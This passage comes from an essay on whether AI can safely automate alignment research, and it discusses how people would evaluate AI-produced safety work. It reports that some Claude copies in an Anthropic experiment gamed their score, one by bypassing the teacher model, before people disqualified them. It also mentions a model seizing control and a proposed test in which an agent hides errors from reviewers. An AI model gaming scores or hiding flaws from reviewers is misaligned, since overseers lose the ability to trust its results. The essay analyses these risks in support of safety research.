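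A comment on the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how risks were correlated using data from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable given that data, but together they were disastrously wrong when prices fell.

Debate doesn't solve this problem yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Some of the smaller questions are also matters of judgement. Experts may disagree, for example, about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent.

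### Is it enough to recognise good research?

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a case for relying on human judgement in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that if AI generates most of the research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, which he called "a lot easier" than producing it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a more careful version. He says much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so there is reason for optimism about evaluating that part. But he thinks other parts could be especially difficult to evaluate.

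Recent experiments support the optimistic part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's guidance. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. Some copies tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. People detected and disqualified these entries.

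*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar success. Agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce one known failure at a time, such as sycophancy. On average, they overtook the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers after six hours, although each researcher submitted one idea and couldn't refine it against the results. Anthropic says the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and made the model safer in a separate behavioral audit.

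These results show that AI can do useful safety research when there is a good way to score it, but not that people can recognise good research without a score. The second study used benchmarks chosen in advance to avoid relying on open-ended human judgement. In the first, a high score wasn't enough to show that the method was useful. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic thinks that evaluating research could become the main bottleneck and that people may eventually struggle to verify the models' ideas.

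Recognising good research also means rejecting almost all of the bad research. Suppose agents propose 1,000 safety methods and ten of them work. A reviewer who approves 90% of the working methods and 1% of the others will approve nine that work and about ten that don't. More than half of the methods she approves don't work, even though her judgement is excellent by the standards of the experiments with human evaluators.

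Safety research by humans is also less reliable if people can't tell good research from bad, so it isn't automatically a safe alternative to research by AI. But human researchers haven't trained on reviewers' verdicts over thousands of attempts, as an AI model may have, so their mistakes are less likely to be the ones that reviewers miss.

### Learning from failure

Science has often recovered from poor judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike similarly argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve. He is right about failures that developers can see and survive, which are low-stakes in Christiano's sense. But developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to seize control to see whether it would. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) suggests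 that a lack of tasks with safe feedback could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

Another comment on the forum version argues that reviewers will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then count for no more than thousands of human ones, so the main problem would be weak evidence instead of false confidence. This would be reassuring if developers released a model only when the evidence for its safety was strong, but developers who release a model unless someone finds a problem would still release it when the evidence is weak.

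Stricter review could help. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that several teams try to break a safety result before anyone relies on it. This would catch more errors if the teams used different methods and AI models.

An experiment could measure how often reviewers approve flawed AI research. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. To make the test harder, the first team could train the agent on which errors got through and then repeat the exercise with new papers. If reviewers still caught nearly all the errors, the optimists' case would be much stronger.
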